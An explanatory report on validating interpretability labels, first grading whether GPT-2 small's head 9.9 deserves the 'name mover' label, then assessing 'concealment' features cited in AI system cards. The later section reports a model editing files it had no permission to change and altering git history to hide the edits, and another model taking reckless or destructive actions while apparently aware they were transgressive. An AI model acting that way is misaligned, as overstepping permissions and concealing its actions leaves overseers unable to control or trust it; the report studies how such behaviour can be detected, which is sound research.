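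The paper's alternative method needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. The researchers exchanged the weights that control where the heads attend, and separately those that control what they write. They then scored groups of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads resembled others in their own group more than they resembled heads in other groups. For the name circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28. The other name movers were also closer to head 10.0 than heads from other groups. This is modest support for the grouping, though two heads that hardly affect the output would also look interchangeable. The result does not show whether "name mover" is the right name for the group.

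### Grading "head 9.9 is a name mover"

The table applies these standards to the label, using the evidence from GPT-2 small and related models.

| Standard | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence fits the level of the claim | The label names an operation, and tests of the head's weights address that operation | Met |
| Independent second method | Path patching and analysis of the weights both support it | Met |
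| Second model family | Researchers found name movers in Pythia as well as GPT-2 | Met for the role |
| Assumptions stated and tested | Wang and colleagues tested completeness, but did not list their assumptions | Partly met |
| A test the label could have failed | Copying tests came after the name, but with no pass mark set in advance | Partly met |
| Explicit rule for using the label | Researchers use different tests and cut-offs | Missing |
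| Specific to names | The head's weights also implement many other relations between tokens | Not met |
| Coverage of ordinary text | No figure comparable to those for head 10.7 | Untested |
| Effects on other tasks | No systematic comparison | Untested |

The most important gap is the lack of a rule for deciding which heads count as name movers. Under *philosophy of science*, Mechanistic Validity calls for a rule of the form "a head is a name mover if and only if" it meets certain measurable conditions. Head 9.9 passes both published copying tests, but another 23 heads pass the looser one. A good rule would also have to cover attention, because a head whose weights can copy names doesn't move any unless it attends to them.

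Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on the name circuit, another of the project's assessments, accepts "name mover" as a well-supported label because of the evidence from the weights. That seems right if the label means only that the head copies names. But the assessment lists evidence from other models as untested, although Merullo and colleagues had found a similar circuit in GPT-2 medium in 2023 and Tigges and colleagues had studied one in Pythia in 2024. The assessment also estimates an overlap of 0.61 between circuits found from weights and those found by patching, though it notes that nobody has reported a systematic comparison. The two methods agree about head 9.9, but their agreement about the whole circuit remains unproven.

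Researchers could easily test coverage by sampling ordinary text where head 9.9 has a large effect and counting how often it attends to a name and raises that name's logit. If it did so 90% of the time, "name mover" would describe most of what the head does. At 20%, the label would misrepresent the head's usual behavior, even though the head would still copy names in the 15 templates. Quirke's transfer test would be less informative, since copying doesn't require a stored instruction.

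Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* suggests, as a further experiment, training the ability out of the model and checking whether the name movers lose their copying structure. If they kept it, they might be serving other tasks too. A model can keep an ability after a particular head stops playing its role in it, as happened with head 4.6 in Pythia-160M.

### "Concealment" features in a system card

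AI companies publish system cards that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and some of these cards now include evidence from inside the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 makes the modest claim that attribution graphs and SAE features are "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

The card for a later model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), uses labelled features to interpret misconduct. In one incident, which kenhuangus recounts in *Agentic AI*, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered git, which records changes to code, to hide the edits. Features that Anthropic associated with "concealment, strategic manipulation, and avoiding suspicion" were active alongside the relevant reasoning, even where the model's written reasoning gave no explicit sign of any of these.

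According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, the features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features had a causal effect.

The evidence directly supports a component finding, that these features were active during the incidents. The gradients also give an estimate of whether the features affected the output, which an intervention could confirm. Calling a feature "concealment" is a role claim and needs evidence from other texts. Saying that the model hid its edits because it wanted to avoid suspicion is a behavioural explanation. Activity alone can't establish this, because a command that removes edits from a change history is about concealment whoever wrote it, and would also activate a feature that only tracks the topic.

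Some simple controls could separate these possibilities:

- Give the model the same commands as another agent's work and ask for a summary. If the features are just as active, they don't show that the model itself intends to hide anything.
- Ask it to remove a leaked password from a project's history with the owner's permission, which involves hiding something but no wrongdoing.
- Suppress the features before the model covers its tracks. If it still edits the files but stops hiding the edits, and suppressing equally active features has no such effect, the features probably contribute to the concealment.

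None of this casts doubt on the incident. The altered history is better evidence of concealment than any feature. The features are most useful when neither the model's actions nor its written reasoning reveals the concealment. The accuracy of the labels also matters most in those cases, because there is less other evidence to check them against.

Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and Anthropic's card for the model (June 2026) reports that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. This could mean that the model's activations distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones, which a classifier and suitable controls could establish. It could also mean that the model takes this information into account when it decides to go ahead. Testing that would require changing the information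 and seeing whether the decision changes. If only the first interpretation is true, a monitor could still use the information to stop the action, but strengthening the signal inside the model might do nothing to prevent it.
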